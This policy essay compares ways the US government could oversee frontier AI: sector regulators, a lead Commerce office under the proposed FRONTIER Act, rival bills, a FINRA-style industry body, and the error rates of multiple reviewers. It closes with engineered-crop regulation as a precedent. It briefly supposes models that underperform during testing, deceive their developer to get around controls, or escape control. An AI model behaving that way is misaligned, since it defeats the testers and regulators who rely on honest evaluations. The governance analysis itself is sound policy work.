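Nobody is responsible for risks that cut across sectors, and the missing check on other companies' models is part of that problem. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told NTIA that without rules across sectors, developers of general-purpose AI could compete by lowering their safety standards. Lee Tiedrich, a specialist in technology ethics at Duke University, suggested that agencies first review what they can already do, so that Congress knows which gaps to fill. That is sensible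 for foreseeable gaps, but filling the largest one would make some ministry a regulator of the models themselves.

Critics also expect ministries to issue conflicting orders. A bank supervisor might want a developer to keep records of everything its model does for a bank, while a health ministry wants patients' conversations deleted. Supporters can reply that banks and hospitals need different rules, and that the developer can sell them differently configured products. Separate configurations don't help with decisions that affect every customer, such as whether to withdraw a model. Agencies' responsibilities can also conflict within one field. Some legal experts foresee confusion among regulators and question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. State boards license doctors, and in May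 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board took action over an AI chatbot, the first case of its kind, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026).

The third objection is that many agencies know too little about AI. NTIA found that not every sector regulator had enough expertise to define and apply accountability measures in all cases. It suggested that a body with expertise across sectors could provide technical and legal support, and Google DeepMind proposed that sector regulators follow guidance from a central agency. Under both proposals, sector regulators would stay in charge of particular uses but would need outside help.

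MITRE's proposal to equip the existing regulators would cost money. Ball notes that the US agency enforcing export controls on AI chips has outdated computer systems and hasn't received the funding it needs, despite frequent support from both parties. Equipping a dozen regulators could require winning a similar budget fight for each one.

Even a well-staffed agency needs information that the companies it usually deals with may not have. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a company building a medical device on someone else's model may have limited access to confidential details about that model. The FDA has asked whether model developers could send such details directly to the agency in confidential files, which device makers could then cite in their applications. But the files would be voluntary, and a developer that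 earned little from medicine might not submit one.

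## The case for a lead body that others must consult

A lead body with legal powers could demand confidential details about a model from its developer once and pass them to every regulator that needs them. Health regulators, bank supervisors and defence officials would keep their own powers and gain a right to comment before the lead body acts.

Much of the theory comes from two American law professors, Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi. Their article *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) explains why lawmakers so often give several agencies overlapping or fragmented powers, and argues that merging agencies won't solve the resulting problems. They favor legal duties to interact, formal agreements between agencies, and joint policymaking instead. Freeman and Rossi (2012) adapted the article into a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), drawing partly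 on policies Freeman had worked on in the White House. Responding to the article, Biber (2012) agrees that the problem is permanent, because a government always has to decide how far to combine or split decisions. A new AI regulator, for example, would still have to agree with the FDA on which of them oversees a medical chatbot.

Agencies often cooperate without being required to. According to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, the average US law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, and most policymaking between agencies is voluntary. Voluntary cooperation takes little effort and is flexible, but an agency can stop cooperating as soon as its interests change. The case for a lead body therefore depends heavily on which duties the law imposes.

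### Seven coordination duties, from weakest to strongest

The weakest duty is to share data. A lead body might have to send the bank supervisor its test results for any model that banks use. Sharing creates a security risk, since a report on how a model hacks into hospital computers is easier to steal when more agencies hold copies. Developers may also write less candid reports if they expect an enforcement agency to read them. A reluctant agency can send a summary instead of the data, send it late, or classify it so highly that nobody at the other agency is cleared to read it.

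Consultation takes staff time in both agencies, and the deciding agency can make it worthless by asking for advice after it has decided, or by allowing three days for comments on a 300-page file. An agency is more likely to take advice seriously when ignoring it is risky. Under the US Endangered Species Act, an agency whose project may harm a protected species must consult wildlife officials, who write a formal opinion. The agency may reject the opinion, but it then risks legal liability for harming the species. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court recognised that these opinions have a powerful coercive effect.

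A duty to reply in writing makes advice harder to ignore. When the US electricity regulator licenses a dam, it must base the conditions that protect fish on wildlife agencies' recommendations, or publish findings that explain why it rejected them. Written reasons take lawyers' time and give opponents material for a lawsuit. But an agency can meet the duty with standard paragraphs that would fit any case. In frontier AI, it could also classify weak reasons so that only a few officials would see them.

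Agencies can also write rules jointly. In 2010 the EPA and the federal road-safety agency issued joint standards for greenhouse gases and fuel economy, so carmakers could design one fleet to satisfy both. Joint rules take longer, though, because every agency has to wait for the slowest one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave several financial regulators nine months to write a joint rule on bankers' bonuses, and they still hadn't finished it in 2024. Agencies that can't agree may also leave a disputed term vague and then enforce it differently.

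Requiring another agency's agreement gives that agency a veto, which it can use to bargain for something unrelated. The lead agency can sometimes avoid the veto by calling its decision "guidance" or by dividing it into steps too small to need agreement. A veto's effect is hard to judge from the record. In the roughly fifty years to 2023, the EPA used its power to override wetlands permits issued by the Army Corps of Engineers only 14 times. The Corps may have refused or changed bad applications because it expected a veto, or the EPA may have been reluctant to start a dispute.

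A deadline with a default outcome settles what happens when an agency doesn't answer. But an understaffed agency loses its say if silence counts as consent, and any agency can block a decision by doing nothing if silence counts as refusal. People may also try to get around a deadline by restarting it. US states have at most a year to rule on whether a dam meets their water quality standards, and they lose the power to do so if they miss the deadline. California and Oregon agreed with one dam owner that it would withdraw and resubmit its application every year. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the two states had given up their power by doing this.

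Finally, the law can send a dispute to a higher official. The EPA can ask the Army's civilian leaders to review a wetlands permit that a local office of the Corps plans to issue, and US export licensing combines escalation with deadlines. Escalation takes senior officials' time and hands a technical question to people who may know little about it. Staff often avoid it by settling for a weak compromise, since few people want to tell a minister that they couldn't agree.

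All these duties may have political drawbacks. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that coordination imposed by law can make it less clear who is accountable and leave executive agencies insulated from the president, much as independent commissions are. Shah recommends involving the president in the coordination, preferably from the start. People who fear political interference in AI testing might welcome some insulation, but voters would find it harder to know whom to blame.

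### From an advisory hub to an office in Commerce

The lightest version of a lead body would be a central source of guidance for sector regulators, which Google proposed to NTIA. According to Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*, the company called this a "hub-and-spoke approach" and gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as an example of a hub. NIST already publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A hub could save a dozen regulators from each working out how to test a model, but it would have no power over developers, and regulators could ignore its advice.

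In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme AI risks. They suggested that Congress could create a coordinating body made up of several agencies, give the job to an existing department, or set up a new agency. A later bill, with King among its sponsors, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models, certain computer chips and rented computing power, but it did not become law.

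The main House proposals of 2026 also centre on Commerce. In June the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released the draft Great American AI Act. It would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is about ten times its present budget, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

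The draft's sponsors split it into 11 bills because it covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. They put the safety rules for frontier developers in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in July.

Oversight could be split inside a single department. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department, working through an under secretary for standards and innovation. The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, gives its rulemaking powers to a different official, the under secretary for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill never mentions CAISI and that the commerce secretary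 would appoint the new under secretary without Senate confirmation, although the department's other under secretaries need it. If both texts passed unchanged, the department's expert testers and its rule-writers could report to different under secretaries.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The July version applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started to. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that build up with size:

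- Every frontier developer publishes a report on each new model and tells the under secretary about critical safety incidents.
- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, also hire an independent verification organisation, which the under secretary licenses and which can see unredacted records at any time.

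If a verification organisation finds that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight or escaped control. The secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

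No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would keep agencies from issuing contradictory orders, but it might not prevent another order like June's export directive on Fable 5 if officials gave a different reason.

The summary of the July bill includes no duty for the commerce secretary to consult the NSA, the health department or anyone else before issuing an order. So the bill creates a lead body with strong powers over developers but leaves most coordination voluntary. Lawmakers could easily fix this by requiring consultation within a short deadline at each stage of an order.

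Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the revision would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without a Republican co-author.

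### Rival bills

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections. The announcement doesn't name the agency that would use the emergency power. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice and working with the committees that have jurisdiction. Those committees may have their own views about which department should lead.

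Anthropic's draft bill resembles the FRONTIER Act but gives the lead body less freedom, because a judge would have to approve any order to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could ask for such an order, and that the bill would bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model. Requiring a judge's approval would be a check on political misuse, but Commerce might have to explain a secret vulnerability in court, quickly, to someone with no training in the subject.

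A bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would enable testing before release and establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. It defines a frontier model by how well it performs tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health, rather than by a fixed amount of computation. This would cover a small, dangerous model that the 10^26 threshold misses, but somebody would have to test the model to find out whether the law applied to it.

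Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further and create a National AI Charter Authority, modelled on the licensing of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress itself would approve charters for AI companies worth $1 billion or more, and all charters would need renewal every ten years. The authority would run federal testing and oversee compliance, so this is a single-regulator proposal.

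### An industry body under government supervision

Another way to organise oversight is through a private regulator like FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, but US securities law requires most of them to join a body of this kind, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. The attraction for AI is that a private body could pay salaries closer to those at frontier companies.

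Demis Hassabis published a plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body of this kind on 14 July 2026. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required to release a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. The same month, the White House considered a similar plan for a body under the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* also supports a new frontier AI body, called a FARO, which would help develop standards and verify companies' security practices and incident plans before a release.

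The administration has not set up such a body. In September it settled for a voluntary accord with the companies, and the White House task force is still deciding what to recommend. One likely obstacle is that a compulsory version would almost certainly need an act of Congress, because the SEC's authority over FINRA comes from securities law and no comparable law requires AI developers to join such a body. The SEC also knows far more about fraud than about pathogens or malware, so it would have to rely on CAISI and the intelligence agencies to judge whether the industry body was doing its job. That arrangement would again require coordination duties.

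Nguyen and colleagues, who include a former chief AI officer of the NSA and a former chief AI adviser at NIST, think the FINRA model could work. But they think its success depends on questions that the proposals leave open, most obviously funding. Companies that pay their own evaluators may get the evaluations they want, as happened with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent this by having public governors outnumber industry representatives on its board, but public governors can acquire conflicts of interest too. The article proposes that only money from neutral sources fund the writing of standards, that companies pay for shared testing tools, and that independent institutions carry out the evaluations.

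Secrecy is a harder problem. FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was a national security asset, whereas an AI testing body would produce it routinely and become a prime target for spies. The article suggests that a small group with security clearances should help improve the tests but not write them. The public would see unclassified ratings, the company would see confidential findings, and only cleared officials would see the details of a dangerous capability. These rules would have to be in place before the first alarming result, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has set limits on it.

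Evaluators now get access to a model only if its developer agrees, usually under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. The article proposes putting access, including to models that a company uses only internally, into the same multiyear agreements as funding, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. It also warns that tests quickly lose their usefulness and that models change after testing. For now, it recommends certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model at one point in time.

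Foreign governments may not trust an industry-funded American body to set international standards, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. The article recommends reserving board seats for allies and public interest groups. This could ease both concerns, although a larger board would probably decide more slowly.

### The flaw-finder with Commerce in the lead

Suppose the July version of the FRONTIER Act is in force and the company building the flaw-finder counts as very large. Its own tests show that the model can break into hospital systems across the country. The company must report a catastrophic risk to the under secretary, even if it has used the model only internally. The verification organisation can see the full results, and if it considers the danger imminent, the commerce secretary hears of it within 72 hours.

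Under a law with proper coordination duties, the secretary would then send the results to the NSA, the health regulator and the bank supervisor, and give each ten days to comment. The NSA could test the model against flaws it has kept secret. The health regulator could estimate how long it would take to patch infusion pumps safely. The bank supervisor could say how many banks planned to use the model.

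Health officials might advise giving hospitals the model immediately, while the NSA advises delay because the model would expose flaws the NSA uses for spying. If the law required the NSA's agreement, the agency could keep hospitals vulnerable without explaining why to anyone who lacks a security clearance. If Commerce instead had only to consult the NSA and reply in writing, it could overrule the agency, and the NSA could take the dispute to the White House. That seems better, since someone who answers for both hospitals and intelligence would make the choice.

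The secretary might then let hospitals and banks use the model for two months before the public gets access. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, so the secretary would need a final order, with a written finding, to cover the whole period. If the danger fell short of "imminent catastrophic risk", the act would provide no power to delay the release.

The break-in by the criminal gang shows another limit. The July summary defines a critical safety incident as theft of or unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. An attack on one hospital that injured a dozen patients might meet none of these tests, so the developer might not have to report it. The police and the health regulator would know about the attack, but Commerce would learn of it only if they had a duty to share data.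 Commerce is the only agency in a position to ask other developers whether the same trick worked on their models.

### Whether a lead body is only a secretary

Critics of this design doubt that a lead body can make other agencies cooperate. It can call meetings, circulate papers and remind people of deadlines, but it can't discipline an agency that ignores it. An under secretary of commerce ranks well below the secretary of defense. If the two disagree about a classified test, the under secretary will probably lose, even if the law requires consultation. On this view, a lead body adds paperwork without changing what the powerful ministries do.

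Supporters can answer that the lead body mainly needs power over developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could restrict a model without any other agency's permission, which a committee secretary cannot do. Developers would also send their reports to Commerce, so agencies that wanted to see them would have a reason to cooperate. If silence counted as consent by default, an agency that refused to take part would lose its influence over the decision.

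This answer is convincing when the lead body can decide using its own information, but it fails when another agency holds something the lead body needs, such as secret knowledge of weaknesses in the power grid. A default rule lets the lead body act without that knowledge, but it may then decide wrongly. Only a duty to share, backed by staff with security clearances and quick escalation to the president's office, would help. Google's hub-and-spoke model has none of this and no power over developers, so the criticism applies to it almost completely.

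A lead body with strong powers also brings its own department's priorities to the job. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business and exports, so its secretary might hesitate to stop a leading American company from releasing a model. Consultation would let other agencies object, but under the July bill none of them could act on a danger if Commerce did not. A law could reduce this risk by letting the health or homeland security secretary demand a written decision from Commerce within a few days and appeal to the White House if the answer was no.

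## Whether more reviewing agencies catch more errors

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a dangerous model could stay on the market because the commerce secretary wrongly thought it was safe. A second agency with the power to stop models could catch that mistake, but it could also block a harmless model.

Reviewers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) show that an organisation's structure affects how often it makes each error. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so an inventor whom one bank turns down can try another. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

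Oversight is a hierarchy if every agency must approve a model. It becomes a polyarchy if a developer can choose among several agencies and needs approval from only one.

### Three reviewers and one model

Suppose each reviewer passes a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the true ones. Suppose also that the reviewers' errors are independent, meaning one reviewer's mistake doesn't change the probability of another's.

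If all three reviewers must approve, an unsafe model gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. If one approval is enough, the model is blocked only when all three reject it, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, so it gets through with probability 0.488. Under majority rule, it gets through if exactly two reviewers approve (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.096) or all three do (0.008), for a total of 0.104. Replacing 0.2 with 0.9 and 0.8 with 0.1 gives the figures for safe models.

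| Rule | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 20% | 90% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| Two of the three must approve | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| Any one of the three can approve | 48.8% | 99.9% |

Deciding by majority vote among three reviewers stops more unsafe models and blocks fewer safe ones than relying on a single reviewer. Requiring all three to approve stops nearly every unsafe model but also blocks more than a quarter of the safe ones.

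The choice between these two rules depends on how common unsafe models are and how much harm they do. If ten models in every 100 are unsafe, requiring unanimity instead of a majority stops about one more unsafe model and blocks about 22 more safe ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model does at least 23 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If only one model in 100 is unsafe, the harm has to be about 250 times as great. Releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen might well do that much harm, but releasing one that gives bad tax advice would not.

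Reviews also cost money, so *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats both the number of reviewers and the number of approvals required as choices, and weighs the errors avoided against the cost of each extra evaluation. Engineers have a theorem that unreliable parts can make a completely reliable system, but Sah (1991) points out that this requires an infinite number of parts, at infinite cost.

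### When reviewers share a test

The assumption that agencies make errors independently is the one most likely to fail for frontier AI. Three agencies might all rely on CAISI's test results, or hire people who learned to test models at the same companies. If a model performed below its real ability during testing, all three might underestimate it.

Suppose the three reviewers have the same error rates as before, but one shared test decides all their verdicts in half of all cases, and they judge independently in the other half. A rule requiring unanimous approval would then pass 10.4% of unsafe models, compared with 0.8% under full independence, and about 81% of safe ones. Three fully independent reviewers deciding by majority would pass the same share of unsafe models and block far fewer safe ones.

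Adding more reviewers hardly helps, because they all rely on the same test, which lets through 10% of unsafe models. If ten reviewers all had to approve a model, 10% of unsafe models would still pass, but only 62% of safe ones would.

The best reviewer to add is therefore one that works differently from the existing ones, such as the NSA, which has secret knowledge of software flaws, or a health regulator that can judge whether a hospital could cope with an attack. A second civilian team running the same public tests as the first would add much less.

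Testers are scarce, so adding agencies could weaken each one's team. Suppose one good team passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and splitting it among three agencies leaves each agency passing 80% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. By majority vote, the three agencies would pass 89.6% of safe models and 35.2% of unsafe ones, so the original team would do better on both counts.

### Reviews in sequence and in parallel

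Three 30-day reviews take 90 days in sequence and 30 days if done at once. If every agency must approve a model, reviewing in sequence saves some work because the first rejection ends the process. An unsafe model would need an average of 1.24 reviews instead of three, but a safe one would need 2.71. If nine in ten models are safe, the agencies save only about 15% of the work, and every model that passes waits three times as long.

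Parallel reviews take as long as the slowest agency takes. If each of three agencies independently has a one-in-ten chance of running late, there is a 27% chance that at least one will. A shortage of testers could also force the agencies to take turns, if all three need the only team in the country that can test whether a model gives help with pathogens.

Accuracy also depends on whether the agencies review a model one after another or at the same time. An official who knows that two agencies have already approved a model may look less hard for a reason to reject it, so simultaneous reviews are more likely to stay independent.

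Delay can be dangerous, as it would be for hospitals waiting for the flaw-finder. Companies also have to deal with each reviewer. Xiong, Wang and colleagues found in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* that contractors' compliance costs in Chinese public-private partnerships rose with overlap among government bodies. Construction contracts differ greatly from AI testing, but preparing the same evidence for several officials is expensive in either field.

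### Backups and the people who rely on them

The classic defence of overlapping agencies is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau. Landau describes an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate. He concludes that an airliner is reliable because it is so redundant, and argues that government can benefit from redundancy too. But since the pilot had no spare rudder, the example supports having different safeguards more than it supports having several copies of one.

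*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* gives a hypothetical example. If the agency responsible for offshore drilling fails to enforce its safety standards, a Coast Guard inspection of a rig might still find a violation.

However, Gersen (*Designing Agencies*, 2011) warns against treating agencies like engine parts, because people change their behaviour when they know they have a backup. Politicians often see only whether the agencies succeeded or failed together, so they can't tell which one deserves credit or blame. Each agency can then do less and hope the others will do the work, which economists call free-riding.

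Suppose a careful agency working alone catches 80% of unsafe models, while three agencies that rely on each other catch only 40% each. Even if all three must approve a model, 21.6% of unsafe models get through, slightly more than the 20% the careful agency would miss. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argues that when Congress gives several agencies the same job, the most common result is neglect.

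In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) models a politician who chooses how many agencies to assign to a task. The agencies may want a different policy from the politician, and they decide what policy to pursue or how hard to work. Extra agencies can help when all of them disagree with the politician. They help less if even one agency wants roughly what the politician wants, and free-riding can then make several agencies less effective than one. A politician who can take the job away from an agency that performs badly may not need extra agencies.

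For frontier AI, this suggests that the value of a second reviewer depends on what each agency wants. If Commerce officials care mostly about exports, a second reviewer could be valuable to a president who wants strict testing. If CAISI's testers already want to find every danger, adding a second team might make both teams less careful. The conditions for free-riding seem likely to hold, since a missed danger could stay hidden for months and an overworked agency has a strong incentive to assume that somebody else is checking. The threat to take the job away from an agency is weak when few testers are available, because Congress might have nobody else to give it to.

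Free-riding can also affect the people who oversee the agencies. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislative overseers who can each investigate an agency at a cost, and who all learn what any one of them finds. At some levels of cost, they investigate less than would be in their joint interest, because each waits for another to do it. A duty to share test results could have the same effect on agencies. Assigning each test to a named agency and requiring a record of the work would remedy this by making it clear who must produce each result.

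### Overlap, underlap and conflicting goals

Lawmakers sometimes create overlap to reach a compromise rather than to catch errors. Freeman and Rossi explain that legislators with different aims may give a job to two agencies because neither alone would produce a policy they could all accept. In their example of car emissions, one agency is likely to favour the environment and the other to be gentler on established carmakers. Two agencies that share a job for this reason may be good at bargaining with each other but no better than one agency at spotting danger.

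Gersen separates two questions about how Congress assigns power: whether to give it to one agency or several, and whether to cover the whole field or only part of it. An unclear statute can leave it uncertain whether two agencies both have authority or neither does, a gap Gersen calls an "underlap".

Congress could deliberately leave the boundary between agencies' jurisdictions vague, hoping that agencies will build expertise to claim more jurisdiction. This works only if agencies want more, and Gersen finds little evidence that they generally do. The EPA insisted that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and for many years the FDA said the same about tobacco. An agency with hardly any AI testers would have good reason to deny authority over frontier models, since claiming it would mean taking the blame for any disaster. A vague boundary could therefore easily leave frontier models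 with no agency overseeing them.

Agencies may also neglect part of a job that is clearly theirs. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that an agency with several goals will tend to do badly on any goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with an easier one. The FDA, for example, has to approve new drugs quickly and also keep unsafe ones off the market. Such neglect doesn't require capture. If superiors reward what they can count, even officials who share their aims will concentrate on it.

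This applies to frontier AI. Commerce can count exports, and the NSA can count the foreign networks it has entered, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a delayed release prevented. A single specialist regulator with fewer goals would face less pressure to favor what it can measure, though it would still have to balance safety against speed, which is easier to measure.

Biber's remedies include splitting conflicting goals between agencies and having one agency monitor another by commenting on its decisions or blocking them. Blocking enforces minimum standards better, but it can lead to expensive lawsuits or take up a lot of the president's time.

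The evidence from failed regulators is less clear. Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail*, as described in a review published by the Cato Institute, covers the US regulator of offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Federal Reserve, and a Japanese agency that both promoted and oversaw nuclear power. All three had multiple and sometimes conflicting duties, but most agencies do, including ones that do well. Three failures therefore can't show that conflicting duties were the cause.

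### Splitting regulators to prevent collusion

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) formalises the argument that several regulators are harder to capture than one. In models of this kind, a company knows something the government wants to find out, such as its true costs. A regulator who discovers it can report it, or hide it in return for a favour. The government can prevent such deals by making honesty worth more to the regulator than the favour.

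Splitting the monitoring between two regulators can reduce what the government must pay them to report honestly. Neither regulator knows what the other has found, so neither knows how much the company would pay for silence. A regulator who wants to be certain that the company will accept an offer has to ask for a small bribe, which the government can outbid more easily.

The result depends on regulators making only safe offers, meaning offers the company would accept whatever its circumstances. The regulators must also gather separate information and not collude with each other. It is doubtful that these conditions hold for frontier AI. An official's reward for favouring a developer would more likely be a future job than a bribe, and officials at every agency might hope for jobs at the same five or so companies. If two agencies relied on one testing centre, a developer would need to win over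 only that centre.

Estache and Martimort argue in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions* that elected regulators may be no more independent than experts who move between an agency and the industry, since the two groups may simply represent different interests. One safeguard is to involve both the executive and the legislature in choosing regulators.

Splitting oversight between regulators can also make it less efficient. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) compares one regulator with two that act one after the other. With two, the outcome is less efficient, but the company makes less profit from knowing more than the government does. A government might accept some inefficiency to limit the advantage that frontier developers get from secrecy. That trade-off would be harder to justify if both regulators depended on the same testers.

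### Facts that would decide the matter for AI

It would be most useful to know how often different testers miss the same danger. A government could measure this by having two teams separately test the same 100 models, each with a deliberately planted danger. If each team misses 20 and their errors are independent, they should have about four misses in common. If a shared method determines the result in half the cases, they should have about 12 in common, and if both teams are effectively running the same test, they should have all 20 in common.

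Comparing reviewers on real releases would take much longer. If five companies each release four frontier models a year and one in ten is unsafe, regulators would see two unsafe models a year. At that rate, it would take decades to distinguish a reviewer that misses 10% of unsafe models from one that misses 20%.

The same experiment could measure free-riding. Officials could tell some teams that a second agency will check their work and tell others that nobody will, then compare how many dangers they find. They could also test a large team before and after splitting it into three, to measure how much accuracy the government loses by dividing its testers among agencies.

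Whether more agencies catch more errors also depends on how many qualified people would work for the government at a salary it could afford. If there are only enough for one good team, a second agency with a veto would mostly repeat that team's mistakes. If there are enough for three good teams, and the teams use different methods, a majority rule could catch more dangerous models and block fewer safe ones than any one team would.

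## Gaps and overlaps in the US regulation of engineered crops

The United States has divided oversight of engineered crops among three agencies for forty years, so there is a long record of the gaps and duplicated work under such an arrangement. An engineered crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered directly, for example by inserting a bacterial gene so that maize makes its own insecticide. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) decides whether the plant could harm other plants. The EPA regulates any pesticide the plant makes, and the FDA handles most other food safety questions.

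### Why the White House used existing laws

In spring 1984 the Reagan administration set up a working group to decide whether laws on food, drugs and farming could also cover genetic engineering. In the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), the group judged that existing laws would mostly be enough. It thought they could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner than new legislation could. The group also saw no workable single law, because engineered products ranged from medicines to pesticides and different agencies already regulated each kind. It wanted to ensure safety without holding back what the White House expected to become "a major industrial force", in the words of a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1986).

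Under the Framework, a product's use determines who regulates it. One agency should handle each use where possible. Where several have a role, the Framework names a lead agency: USDA for plants and animals, the FDA for foods and animal drugs, and EPA for microbes that serve as pesticides. The agencies agreed to let their scientists take part in one another's reviews, and a committee of senior officials was to keep those reviews consistent. As written, the Framework divided jurisdiction among the agencies and added some of the duties of a lead-body system. But the lead agency could not overrule the others, because each had to apply its own statutes.

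The Framework also left out plants that make their own pesticides, apparently because its drafters did not foresee them. Companies began field-testing such plants a year later.

### One maize variety and three agencies

Dow AgroSciences' Event 22, a maize engineered to make an insecticide, passed through all three agencies before farmers could buy it. ("Event" is the industry's word for one particular insertion of new DNA.) GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, sets out the route for a plant of this kind:

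1. The company notifies USDA of its first small field trials or, for riskier plants, applies for a permit. It must keep the maize from mixing with other crops.
2. Once trials exceed 10 acres, the company needs an experimental permit from EPA and must submit data on toxicity and environmental effects. If the insecticide could end up in food or animal feed, EPA must also set a maximum residue, known as a tolerance, or grant an exemption.
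3. The company petitions USDA to deregulate the plant. If USDA finds that it is unlikely to be a plant pest, anyone may grow and transport it without USDA's oversight.
4. EPA decides whether to register the insecticide for sale. It can attach conditions, such as requiring farmers to plant some ordinary maize nearby so that insects don't become resistant.
5. The company sends the FDA a safety summary comparing the food's nutrients, toxins and allergens with those of ordinary maize. If the FDA is satisfied, it replies that it has no further questions. This step is voluntary, but in the FDA's experience companies wait for the letter before selling.

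The three agencies had to act together in February 2008, after Dow discovered traces of an unapproved engineered maize, Event 32, in seed it was selling. Farmers had planted about 72,000 acres with the affected seed over two years. USDA issued an emergency notice, EPA ordered sales to stop, and the three agencies published a joint statement that the maize posed no health risk, since its insecticide was identical to one EPA had already reviewed. USDA told Japan and other buyers about the similarity, and GAO found no detectable economic damage. A single regulator would probably not have handled the incident better.

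### What the agencies achieved

By July 2008 USDA had approved 73 of the 113 petitions it had received, EPA had registered 29 engineered pesticides in maize, cotton and potatoes, and the FDA had completed 72 consultations. Engineered varieties made up 80 per cent of the maize and 92 per cent of the soybeans planted in the United States that year. Congress had passed no new statute for engineered crops. The Plant Protection Act of 2000 mostly consolidated older laws, and USDA carried its existing rules over unchanged.

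The system could also be quick. In the 1990s, a virus was destroying Hawaii's papaya farms, and scientists engineered a resistant variety called Rainbow. The three agencies reviewed it in about two years, and growers could plant it commercially in 1998, according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*.

Each agency also used expertise it already had. EPA could turn to a standing panel of pesticide scientists when judging whether a new protein might cause allergies. In response to the GAO report, the trade association BIO pointed to two decades of use without evidence of harm to health and argued that new monitoring would waste money.

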